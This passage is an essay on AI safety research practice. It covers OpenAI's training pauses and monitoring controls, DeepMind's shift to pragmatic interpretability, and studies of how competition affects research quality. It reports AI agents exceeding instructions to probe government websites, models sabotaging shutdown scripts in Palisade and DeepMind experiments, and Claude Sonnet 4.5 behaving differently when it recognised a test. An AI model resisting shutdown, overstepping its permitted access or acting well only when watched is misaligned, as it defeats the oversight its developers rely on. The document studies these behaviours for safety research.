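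OpenAI used the time mainly to contain and monitor its models. It isolated programs that run model-written code, restricted internet access, and extended automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models used tools. Staff who received the most serious kind of alert were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs.

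A month later OpenAI paused again, after its agents exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the second pause in three months. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November.

During that pause OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The delay looks like a real change from April 2025, when the company overruled its testers because users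 liked the model. However, the danger was also much greater this time, and OpenAI announced the delay while the industry was under pressure over safety, the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

The November document divides safety work into three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release. A model has to pass a review before moving to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

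OpenAI also wants to introduce safety cases, which safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI systems become more complex in unexpected ways as their abilities grow.

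A safety case need not explain the model's behaviour. A company could argue that a training run is safe because the model has no internet connection and staff can stop it in 35 seconds, whatever the model is trying to do. That may be a good argument during training, but it becomes weaker once millions of people are using the model, because OpenAI then has to predict how it will behave in situations that nobody has tested. OpenAI's guidelines also call for investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. These investigations seem more likely than the containment rules to produce understanding.

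### Anthropic's changed commitment

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors kept going. A company that stops alone may lose its influence over how others build AI, and more careful developers are more likely to stop.

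Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. Others saw the change as a broken promise. In November 2026 more than 1,000 people signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the statement's organisers cited the February decision.

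OpenAI's pauses weaken Kaplan's argument a little, because they show that a leading company can stop some of its work for two weeks without waiting for its rivals. But the policy Anthropic abandoned could have required a much longer and more expensive stop. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic maintained that its commitment to safe scaling hadn't changed and that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Outsiders would need to see evidence from its training runs to judge that.

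### Would more time have produced understanding?

Another week before the April 2025 release could easily have prevented the sycophancy if OpenAI had spent that time following up its testers' doubts. Sharma and colleagues had already published tests for sycophancy in 2023. The extra week would have produced a warning and probably a different mix of reward signals, but explaining the fault would have required more work, because OpenAI would have had to compare different versions of the update.

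OpenAI could have made that comparison after the rollback, when it would no longer have delayed a release. It may have done so privately. A company in its position has little commercial reason to make the comparison, because the old model works again and the next update will use different data and signals. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's approach as "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". Deployment revealed the sycophancy within two days, but it couldn't separate the effects of changes that OpenAI had released together.

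The difficulty of tracing sycophancy to its causes is also part of the explanation. Yang's group had complete training recipes and no product to release, but still couldn't trace sycophancy to a single source. Shapira's group could predict which way training would push a model, but only after measuring which answers its reward model scored higher.

OpenAI's researchers could learn more from the smaller training runs the company began in August 2026 than from the pauses. They could use these runs to predict, before the largest run resumes, which kinds of misbehaviour will increase and by roughly how much. If the predictions are wrong, the researchers will at least know which part of their explanation to doubt.

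## Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team led by Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) that it had given up trying to explain neural networks completely and had spent the past year moving to narrower problems on which it could test its progress. The team thought that far more capable AI might arrive fairly soon and was disappointed by how little the more ambitious work had achieved. Its deadline came from a forecast, unlike the demonstration dates that DARPA had set for Martin Marietta's engineers.

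### Reading a network's activations

Mechanistic interpretability began with the hope of reverse-engineering neural networks, as a programmer might recover a program's logic from its machine code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the goal to a very accurate MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". Some researchers hoped such a scan could prove that a model wasn't deceiving anyone.

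As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can read every number, but a single number rarely stands for a single concept. One suspected reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own combination of numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses sparse dictionary learning, a family of methods for separating these combinations. The best known is the sparse autoencoder.

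A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. If x is a list of activations, it calculates

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The first line gives the strength of each feature, with negative values set to zero. The second adds up the active features, each in its own direction, to produce x̂, a copy of x. In a common version, training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

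‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the copy, and the second penalises the total strength of the features.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly from the first feature at strength 1.2 and the second at 1.6, or from the third alone at strength 2. Training favours the third feature alone because its total strength is 2, compared with 2.8 for the pair. If that feature is active mainly on French text, a researcher can label it "French". The 16 million patterns that OpenAI found in GPT-4 were features of this kind.

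### What better reconstruction scores didn't show

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It judged them mainly by how well the model still worked when their reconstructions replaced its original activations, for a given number of active features. The team found designs that scored better and showed that the method still worked on very large models. But in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said of the first half of 2024, "I honestly don't think I learned that much".

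Nobody knew how to interpret the score. A perfect copy would have been a great success, but it was never likely. If a new design cut the error from 20% to 15%, for example, the remaining 15% could be unimportant noise or could contain the calculation a researcher was looking for. The team had set out to understand networks and ended up trying to beat a benchmark, a shift that can be explained without pressure from a product manager or a conference deadline.

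The researchers learned more when they used the features to make predictions. One prediction was about probes, simple classifiers that detect something, such as a harmful request, from a model's activations. The team reasoned that a probe using only a few readable features should rely on the right evidence and so keep working on unfamiliar kinds of text. These sparse probes mostly generalised no better than ordinary ones. One outside group found them better at detecting personal information, but the sparse probe did worse than an ordinary one when the text was only in English. Attempts to use the features to make models forget particular knowledge also went badly.

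Sparse autoencoders were more useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. For example, researchers used them to discover that a model had internal signals for whether it could recall facts about a person or place, and to help find a goal that others had deliberately trained into a model. When the DeepMind team already knew which concept it wanted to detect or change, simpler methods usually worked better. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders because the results didn't justify how much effort the field was putting into them.

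This is good evidence about sparse autoencoders but weaker evidence about full reverse-engineering. The team considers the autoencoders' copies of model activations too inaccurate to count as reverse-engineering, and it says more time and investment might still achieve more ambitious goals. The team also changed course because most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, such as long chains of reasoning by models acting as agents. Another reason was that better models had made it possible to study questions that had recently been hypothetical, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

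### Proxy tasks and the two-week check

The team now starts with a long-term goal, which it calls a North Star, and a proxy task. Progress toward the goal can't be measured directly, so the team judges it by measuring performance on the proxy task. If the goal is to find out whether a future model is scheming against its developers, the proxy task might be to find a secret goal that colleagues have trained into a current model.

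Researchers then start with the simplest tools. They change the prompt, read the model's written reasoning, train a probe, or steer the model by adding to its activations. They turn to complicated methods only when these fail. Exploratory work can begin without a proxy task, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether a direction is working. By then the researcher should have found a test that the new idea passes. A researcher who hasn't can extend the project for another fixed period, but the team recommends doing that only once. It allows longer periods where experiments are slow.

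Like any measure that people try to maximise, proxy tasks can lead to high scores without progress on the real goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises when a model writes "I should lie now". It would get a perfect score on a badly designed test but miss any model that lied without saying so.

But a proxy task can also test understanding. The team accepts a task as simple as predicting the effect of a change and then making the change, which comes close to the standard set by the philosophers' what-if questions. Its method is therefore compatible with explanation, but it discourages work that might take a year to produce its first prediction.

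### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Nanda's favourite example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Anthropic put the model in invented situations that gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence before a compliance check. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model took no misaligned actions on 100 such prompts, and on more than 80% of them it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

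Its good behaviour might therefore have depended on recognising the test. To find out, Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that represented this recognition. Four came from pairs of sentences. They ran the model on "The following is a fictional scenario" and on "The following is a real scenario", and subtracted the second set of activations from the first:

v = a(fictional) − a(real)

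They then subtracted kv from the model's activations at every word, where k sets the strength. This pushed the model toward treating the situation as real. Another ten directions were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content".

| Test | Remarked on being tested | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, awareness reduced | Older model, Claude Sonnet 4 |
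|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations, 100 prompts | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

The roughly 8% rate that Nanda's team quotes is the largest effect on one test. Most directions produced rates between 1% and 5%, or zero. Pushing the model just as hard along ten random features produced no misaligned actions, so the effect wasn't simply damage from the interference. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained some but not all of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over older models.

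Nanda said in his talk that ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless here and that subtracting one pair of prompts had worked. The system card describes a larger role for sparse autoencoders. They were first used to show that features for fake and fictional content had become stronger during training. In a separate set of longer conversations, the two most wide-ranging effects on behaviour came from reducing the "fake or suspicious content" feature and from the fictional-and-real pair. This agrees with the team's own view that autoencoders are good at discovery, even if simple steering works as well once researchers know what to steer.

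The audit corrected a measurement. It didn't patch the model, because Anthropic didn't release the altered version. One reader of Nanda's post asked whether Anthropic had considered steering the released model to behave as if it were always being tested. That would have been a patch, and it might have worked until the model encountered a situation where the steering failed.

The audit produced some understanding, since the researchers suspected a hidden influence on the test results and confirmed it by changing the activations. But they couldn't predict which directions would matter or on which tests, and Anthropic wrote that it didn't yet understand the mechanism. It suggested that recognising a test might make the model's ethical principles more prominent. Recognising a test doesn't improve behaviour in every model, however. Google DeepMind's safety team later found that Gemini behaved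 worse when it recognised some tests, because it treated them as tests of strategy.

The problem persisted after the audit. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, remarked significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, though this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Gemini and the shutdown script

The team's other main example began with a worrying result from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown program and carried on, and headline writers suggested that they had a survival drive.

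Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how the interpretability team repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team first read the model's written reasoning. When Gemini didn't go ahead with the shutdown, its reasoning repeatedly mentioned the unfinished maths and often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The team inferred that the model had two conflicting instructions and no way to rank them, and tested this by changing the instructions.

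| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Went straight to the shutdown, in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the maths | 100% |

The team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early, so the 7% success rate doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of trials. A run of 1,000 successes is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

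The new instruction was a patch. One of the investigators called it a sticking plaster, and the study warns that the behaviour could return in a slightly different environment. But the experiment as a whole also tested why the behaviour occurred. If conflicting instructions caused it, then removing the conflict should end it even without the new wording, and it did. The same instructions should also work on other models, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 trials each. If the model had a strong survival drive, that drive should have been apparent when the model faced being wiped, but it wasn't. None of these tests used sparse autoencoders or any other access to the model's activations.

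The explanation has limits, because clearer instructions didn't always work when Palisade tried them. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording, and that Palisade's researchers thought ambiguity couldn't be the whole explanation. When Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's wording in its own set-up, it worked less well than the team's wording. An explanation based on unclear priorities also doesn't predict a result in Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important instructions.

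Some readers also thought the study had answered the wrong question. Staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a capable model may avoid shutdown to complete its assigned task, even if it has no drive to survive. One critic argued that this was what safety researchers had feared, and that nobody could write a separate instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might find. The reply was that a model whose goals come from its instructions is much safer than one with lasting goals of its own, because people can tell it in plain language what takes priority. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether that will still work on more capable models, which the experiment couldn't test.

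### Objections to the pragmatic turn

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on the sparse autoencoder for GPT-4, replied to Nanda's post by arguing that researchers should keep aiming for full understanding. He compared the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a little information, and the programmer builds up a picture that may be wrong. A debugger can show at once that several assumptions were false. The difference matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they would if a model were pretending to be well behaved.

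Gao also argued that many pragmatic safety methods were certain to fail at some point on future models, and that researchers who knew why a method worked would be more likely to foresee the failure.

He also denied that ambitious work lacks ways to measure progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model completes one simple kind of sentence. Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, components with 64 channels each, for a total of over 1,500 channels. By late 2025, his group could explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the newer work because, as he acknowledged, his group had trained special models to be easy to explain.

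Gao added that every existing method still scored zero on the strictest tests of an explanation. Researchers therefore use weaker tests, and few want to switch to a harder one if their results will then look no more impressive than those in older papers. He wanted the field to reward rigour more. Gao clearly states the incentive explanation, but his point concerns what researchers find worth publishing, and it applies to ambitious work as much as to pragmatic work.

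One person who replied to Gao questioned whether full understanding was possible. A large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. To answer even one question about it with certainty, a researcher would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change the answer. If the goal is only a fairly reliable answer, it isn't obvious how that differs from the pragmatic goal. The respondent still wanted the ambitious work to continue, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

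Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to how Nanda's team chose its problems. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and thought that considering only plans likely to pay off within ten years would have made things worse. He also thought large parts of AI safety no longer even aimed at the kind of science that could solve the problem, unlike the theorists at MIRI, a nonprofit, who had at least tried to understand intelligence itself. Ngo later clarified that this wider complaint wasn't mainly about Nanda's team, whose work he considered more principled than most of his examples.

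Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's wider safety team, replied that many people disagree with Ngo and think incremental work can greatly reduce the danger without a deep theory of intelligence. Shah thought the vast majority of the world's progress had come from incremental work. Speech recognition offers some support for his view, since it advanced a long way through small, measured improvements. But its history doesn't show that the same approach works where a rare failure could be catastrophic and nobody can measure the error rate beforehand.

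Nanda's team had already conceded part of Ngo's point, accepting in its post that basic science may have "heavier tails", meaning that a few projects produce most of the value. For example, if one exploratory project in 50 is worth 100 ordinary ones and the other 49 produce nothing, exploration is still worth twice as much on average. A check after two weeks could easily stop the valuable project along with the rest. Members of the team disagree about how much weight to give this argument, and they want part of the field to keep doing curiosity-driven work. But they expect too many researchers to choose such work anyway because it is enjoyable, so they would direct an additional researcher toward practical problems.

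That last argument depends on how researchers are divided now, which the team admits is hard to tell. A 2026 essay, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, predicts that the new standard will displace the old one. If interpretability has to compete with simpler methods on the same score, the work that survives will be the work that scored higher, whether or not it explained anything. The shutdown study is a counterexample, because its proxy task was to find out why the model acted as it did. The warning seems fairer for projects that aim to build a better detector.

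There is also evidence that explanation and practical results help each other. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Chris Potts of Stanford University, notes that in 2013 a new way of seeing what an image classifier responded to helped Zeiler and Fergus build a record-setting one. Later discoveries about how language models copy patterns led to better network designs.

### What the two approaches produced in 2026

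Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, list the pragmatic approach's results. The interpretability team had helped put probes into Gemini to catch misuse. It had built agents that compare two versions of a model and report how their behaviour differs, and other safety researchers at the company were already using them. It had also helped establish what it calls model forensics, the study of whether suspicious behaviour has a harmful cause, with the shutdown study as an early case. The team still worked on sparse autoencoders too, and released a new set for outside researchers to use on Gemma 3, Google's open model.

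Some of this work was closer to explanation. In one project the team traced most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour to supervised fine-tuning, much as Yang's group had done for sycophancy in smaller models. If the example answers used in that stage were responsible, removing the bad ones should have improved the model, but simple filters failed, and the team published a further study of why. The researchers did not yet know what in that stage caused the behaviour. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, they instead trained Gemini 3 Flash on specially written documents to give it certain traits. That may be the better engineering solution even if the filters' failure remains partly unexplained.

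The ambitious side also produced results. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most of the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they removed every part the model didn't need and studied the small circuit that remained. The circuits' parts often matched recognisable concepts and had connections that people could follow. The paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2026.

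Sparser weights made the models easier to understand but less capable. Sparse models are also extremely expensive to train, and the OpenAI group says in its summary that anyone is unlikely ever to train a leading model this way. Gao hopes that fully explaining a small model would show researchers how to explain a larger one. That hasn't happened yet, but others have taken up the work.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) moves from studying circuits to studying single weights. A weight that seems to do one job in a chosen task may do another elsewhere, so the conference version tests explanations on the full range of the training text, using a language model to automate the work. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the compute needed by looking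 for circuits in ordinary models that are already trained.

One finding from Anthropic is hard to assign to either side. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) takes its name from a theory of the human mind in which a small part of the brain's activity is available for deliberate thought and speech. Using a new tool called the Jacobian lens, Anthropic's researchers found a small, changing set of unspoken words in a model's activations that name the concepts the model is currently reasoning with. They had looked only for internal states that the model could put into words, and were surprised that these also had the other properties the theory describes.

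Other researchers soon used the discovery. In one experiment on a Chinese model, the lens showed the words for "what does this mean" as the model read an ambiguous text, and suppressing them changed its answer. Nanda and others built a benchmark of 3,356 questions for tools that read this workspace. The exploratory discovery had become a proxy task within months, which is roughly how his team thinks curiosity-driven research should go.

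### A forecast as a deadline

Nanda's team cannot postpone the arrival of more capable AI the way a company can postpone a product launch, so working faster may make sense even for researchers who care only about the long-term result.

In the earlier invented example, a 24-month theory project had an expected value of 8, while eight patches in the same time were worth 6.4. Suppose there is a probability q that advanced AI arrives at month 12, and that if it does, only work finished by then is useful. The theory project is then worth 8 − 8q, and patching is worth 6.4 − 3.2q because four patches will be ready either way. Theory is the better choice only if q is below one third. Two researchers with the same values and no pressure from an employer could therefore choose differently because one expects AI to advance faster. The calculation would favour theory more if AI systems could finish the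 half-done project.

A forecast can still distort research if it is wrong, or if people hold it because those around them do. It is also harder to challenge than a launch date, since nobody finds out for years whether it was too early. Shah's team hedges to some extent. In *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, an interview recorded that December, he said the team usually plans between three months and five years ahead.

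The team addresses commercial pressure in its post, denying that it needed to prove its usefulness to Google and saying that it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term goals. Employees would be unlikely to say otherwise in public, but stronger evidence also suggests that commercial pressure did not decide the matter. People outside the AI companies had argued for much the same approach before the team adopted it, and Gao pursued full understanding at OpenAI, which is under at least as much pressure to sell products. The disappointing probes and the inaccurate copies fit the difficulty explanation better, and the success of simple steering gives some support to the effectiveness explanation.

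Google's products have nevertheless begun to shape the work. Shah and Farquhar write that their wider team used to avoid Gemini's immediate priorities because these took a lot of effort and seemed unlike future risks. By July 2026 the team was concentrating more on getting its methods into production. They justify this by the forecast too, since they now expect models like the current Gemini to help build their successors. But a method that has to run inside Gemini must be simple and take little compute, and Nanda's team says nobody will use one that is too complicated. These constraints favour probes over circuits, regardless of which explains more.

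According to Wiblin, who interviewed Shah, Shah thinks that carrying out safety work amid the competing constraints of a leading AI company is now harder than deciding which work to do. Those constraints are at least partly commercial. Neither Shah nor Nanda describes a case in which the constraints stopped a line of research.

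## What studies measure about competition, industry money and research quality

Much of the evidence about pressure on AI researchers comes from their own accounts or from the history of a single project. The best evidence that competition lowers the quality of research comes from biology, where two economists could compare thousands of similar projects.

### The race to publish protein structures

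Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied scientists who work out the shapes of proteins. To do this, a scientist grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it, and adjusts a model of the atoms until it fits the data. Most journals require the scientist to deposit the finished structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which checks its quality. Few fields have such an objective measure of how well someone did the work, separate from its importance.

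Hill and Stein begin with a model of two scientists working on the same protein in secret. Each chooses how long to spend, m, and expects a reward of

e^(−rm) · P · Q(m) · (πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂)

P is the project's potential, and Q(m) is the share of that potential the scientist achieves, which grows with time. The scientist finishes first with probability π and earns a share θ₁ of the credit. Otherwise, the scientist finishes second and earns a smaller share, θ₂. The first factor discounts rewards that come later.

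Suppose a scientist can stop after 12 months with a quality of 0.85 or after 18 months with 0.90. With no rival, and ignoring any discount for delay, waiting is better. With a rival, suppose the chance of finishing first is 80% at 12 months but 30% at 18. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams who lose such races receive 21% fewer citations, so this example assumes the runner-up gets 79% of the credit. Quality multiplied by expected credit is then 0.81 for stopping early and 0.77 for waiting. But if the extra six months raised quality from 0.70 to 0.90, waiting would still be better, by 0.77 to 0.67. A penalty of this size makes people more likely to skip small final improvements than large ones.

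Important projects attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the work that matters most. To test this, Hill and Stein compared about 16,000 structures, each the first of its kind. They estimated a structure's potential by predicting its citations from facts known in advance, such as the type of protein and how many papers others had already written about it. The table compares structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

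| What they measured | How | High potential compared with low |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Whether a second team had already deposited the same structure when the first team's became public | 3.8 percentage points more likely, from about 6% |
| Speed | Time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure | About two and a half months shorter, from 1.8 years |
| Quality | An index of three technical scores | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

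The measure of competition records only whether there was a late-stage race, so it doesn't show how many rivals there were and misses teams that gave up earlier. The measure of speed leaves out the months spent growing the crystal.

Difficulty seems to explain only a small part of why work on high-potential proteins is worse. Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts difficulty, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. Individual scientists also did worse work on their high-potential projects than on their other ones.

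Hill and Stein's best comparison is with structural genomics groups, government-funded teams whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only about 20% of their structures, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, so they had less reason to care about being first. On low-potential proteins, both did equally good work. As potential rose, quality fell faster among the other scientists, by an extra 0.4 standard deviations between the 10th and 90th percentiles of potential, and they sped up by about four months relative to the structural genomics groups.

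Proteins weren't randomly assigned to the two kinds of team, and the structural genomics groups tended to get simpler ones. The quality of their work also fell somewhat as a protein's potential rose, perhaps because they cared a little about being first or because important proteins are harder in ways that size doesn't capture. They also finished more than a year sooner on average, partly because they seldom wrote a paper, so a short project wasn't always a rushed one.

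Hill and Stein found almost no difference in quality between structures that had been in an observed race and those that hadn't, which weakens the evidence. They attribute this to their noisy measure of competition, since quality should depend on how likely a scientist thinks a race is, whether or not one happens. Their alternative uses the fact that human proteins attract more competition than those of other species. It shows a clear negative effect of competition on quality, but only if human proteins differ in quality for no other reason.

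They also ran a survey experiment, this one with random assignment. Among 309 structural biologists, those told that a rival was probably working on the same project expected to submit it after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told there was probably no rival. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six. Surveys of more than 8,000 researchers in other sciences, not including computer science, gave broadly similar results. These answers are causal evidence about what people say they would do.

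Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. This was expensive because it usually required a new crystal and a new experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. A rushed result in AI is often easier to check because a second group can rerun the first group's code with one part changed, as the MIT researchers did with batch normalization. The exception is a result that depends on a training run only a few companies can afford.

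I would expect the same pressure to make AI researchers skip checks, although how much is unknown.

The study also measures how carefully scientists did their work, which is only part of understanding, because an accurate protein structure doesn't explain how the protein does its job.

### Industry's share of AI research

Studies of industry money in AI research include no comparable experiment and mostly count people, papers and citations. In 2004 about 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Eastwood, summarising a *Science* article by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson for MIT's business school, adds that companies have an advantage in computing power and data, which also helps them hire. According to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), companies carried out almost all the training runs that used the most computing, and papers with company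 authors received about twice as many citations as papers without them.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry-funded papers have become more common and more cited. They are also more insular than other papers, and they cite recent work more and older work less. This preference for recent work could mean that researchers are ignoring earlier explanations, or that companies fund newer topics, which have little older work to cite.

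Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* warns that concentrating the leading models in a few companies could reduce competition in research itself. Given Hill and Stein's results, this might not be entirely bad for quality, since a laboratory with no close rival has less reason to rush. But concentration would also leave fewer outsiders able to check the work.

All of these figures are correlations. Companies may make research more influential by paying for it, or they may hire people whose work was already influential. Citation counts are also a poor measure of understanding. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* argues that anyone who draws a large conclusion from a benchmark score should state the extra assumptions it needs, and the same applies to conclusions drawn from citation counts. Concluding that company papers explain more requires assuming that researchers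 cite them for their explanations. Researchers often cite a paper because they used its method or had to beat its score. They also spent three years citing an explanation of batch normalization that was probably wrong.

### What the papers are about

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane and colleagues examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They noted which qualities researchers used to justify their work. Performance was the most common, and others included efficiency, novelty and the ability to generalise. The later papers also had closer ties to large technology companies.

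This is evidence about how successful authors present their research, which may differ from why they did it. An author who wanted to explain something might still open with a score if reviewers expect one. Comparing two periods also cannot show that company money changed the values, because much else about the field changed over those ten years.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined a larger and more recent collection of 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 with authors from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Using keywords and then an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. When they divided the credit for each paper among its authors'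 institutions, this research made up 12% of the universities' papers and 16% of the companies'.

Strauss and colleagues were more concerned about which safety problems the companies studied. Company research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk uses or problems such as misinformation and false answers. Dividing credit in the same way, they counted just 6 company papers and 16 university papers on behaviour such as sycophancy, persuasion and addictive design. A search of titles and abstracts will have missed some relevant papers, but OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy in April 2025 fits this pattern.

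Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with the risk of human extinction, but this is their interpretation, and the counts can't separate the two causes. The categories also don't distinguish patches from explanations, since a paper on training a model to behave well could contain either.

The data also have gaps. They leave out the citations of one OpenAI paper, which has about 13,000, while the total for the whole company is only 17,709. The number of published papers also fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding back results for competitive reasons. Publication counts alone can't show whether a company has stopped looking for explanations or just stopped sharing them.

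Outside computer science, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, traced 255 machine-learning techniques through 4.9 million publications. They labelled some techniques inferential, meaning that they help a researcher see how variables are related, and others predictive. Predictive techniques have been displacing inferential ones in health and the social sciences, first through deep neural networks and, since 2022, through commercial models whose data and workings outsiders can't inspect.

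The labels are a rough guide, because a researcher can use logistic regression, which counts as inference, purely to make predictions. The trend also fits the effectiveness explanation at least as well as the incentive one, since the newer methods often predict better. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold far outperformed earlier methods in a shared evaluation that had been running since 1994, and two of its creators won a Nobel Prize in 2024. It predicts a protein's shape without fully explaining how the protein folds.

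### Leaderboards, reviewers and submission numbers

For *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026), Sadeghi interviewed eight computer science researchers about public rankings of language models. All three who worked on natural language processing said reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the best existing model, and one called this "a tradition". The researchers in human–computer interaction, computer systems and privacy reported no such pressure. In systems and privacy, reviewers judged papers more on formal proofs and guarantees.

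If that difference held up in a larger sample, it would support the incentive explanation, because people with similar training would be responding to different rules. But eight students and postdoctoral researchers, recruited through one Canadian university and personal contacts, are too few to establish it. Fields also differ in what they study, which could account for some of the difference.

Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but kept using them as a rough guide. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. Seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues. One researcher looked for topics the leaderboards covered badly, because new ideas seemed more likely there, so a leaderboard can sometimes lead researchers away from competing on it. Another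 said reviewers had asked why a paper didn't use larger models, which the researcher couldn't afford. Diaz-Rodriguez also complains that large laboratories have an advantage, but argues the point without measuring it.

The growth in submissions is easier to document than its effects. ICLR's 19,525 submissions for 2026 received 76,139 reviews, or about four each. At the same rate, the 60,000 submissions expected for 2027 would need about 234,000 reviews. These figures show a heavy load on reviewers, but they don't measure whether authors are rushing or reviewers are reading less carefully. To isolate the effect of a deadline, researchers could compare how often other groups can reproduce results from similar projects submitted to a conference with a fixed deadline and to a journal that takes submissions all year.

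### How weak methods can spread without anyone choosing them

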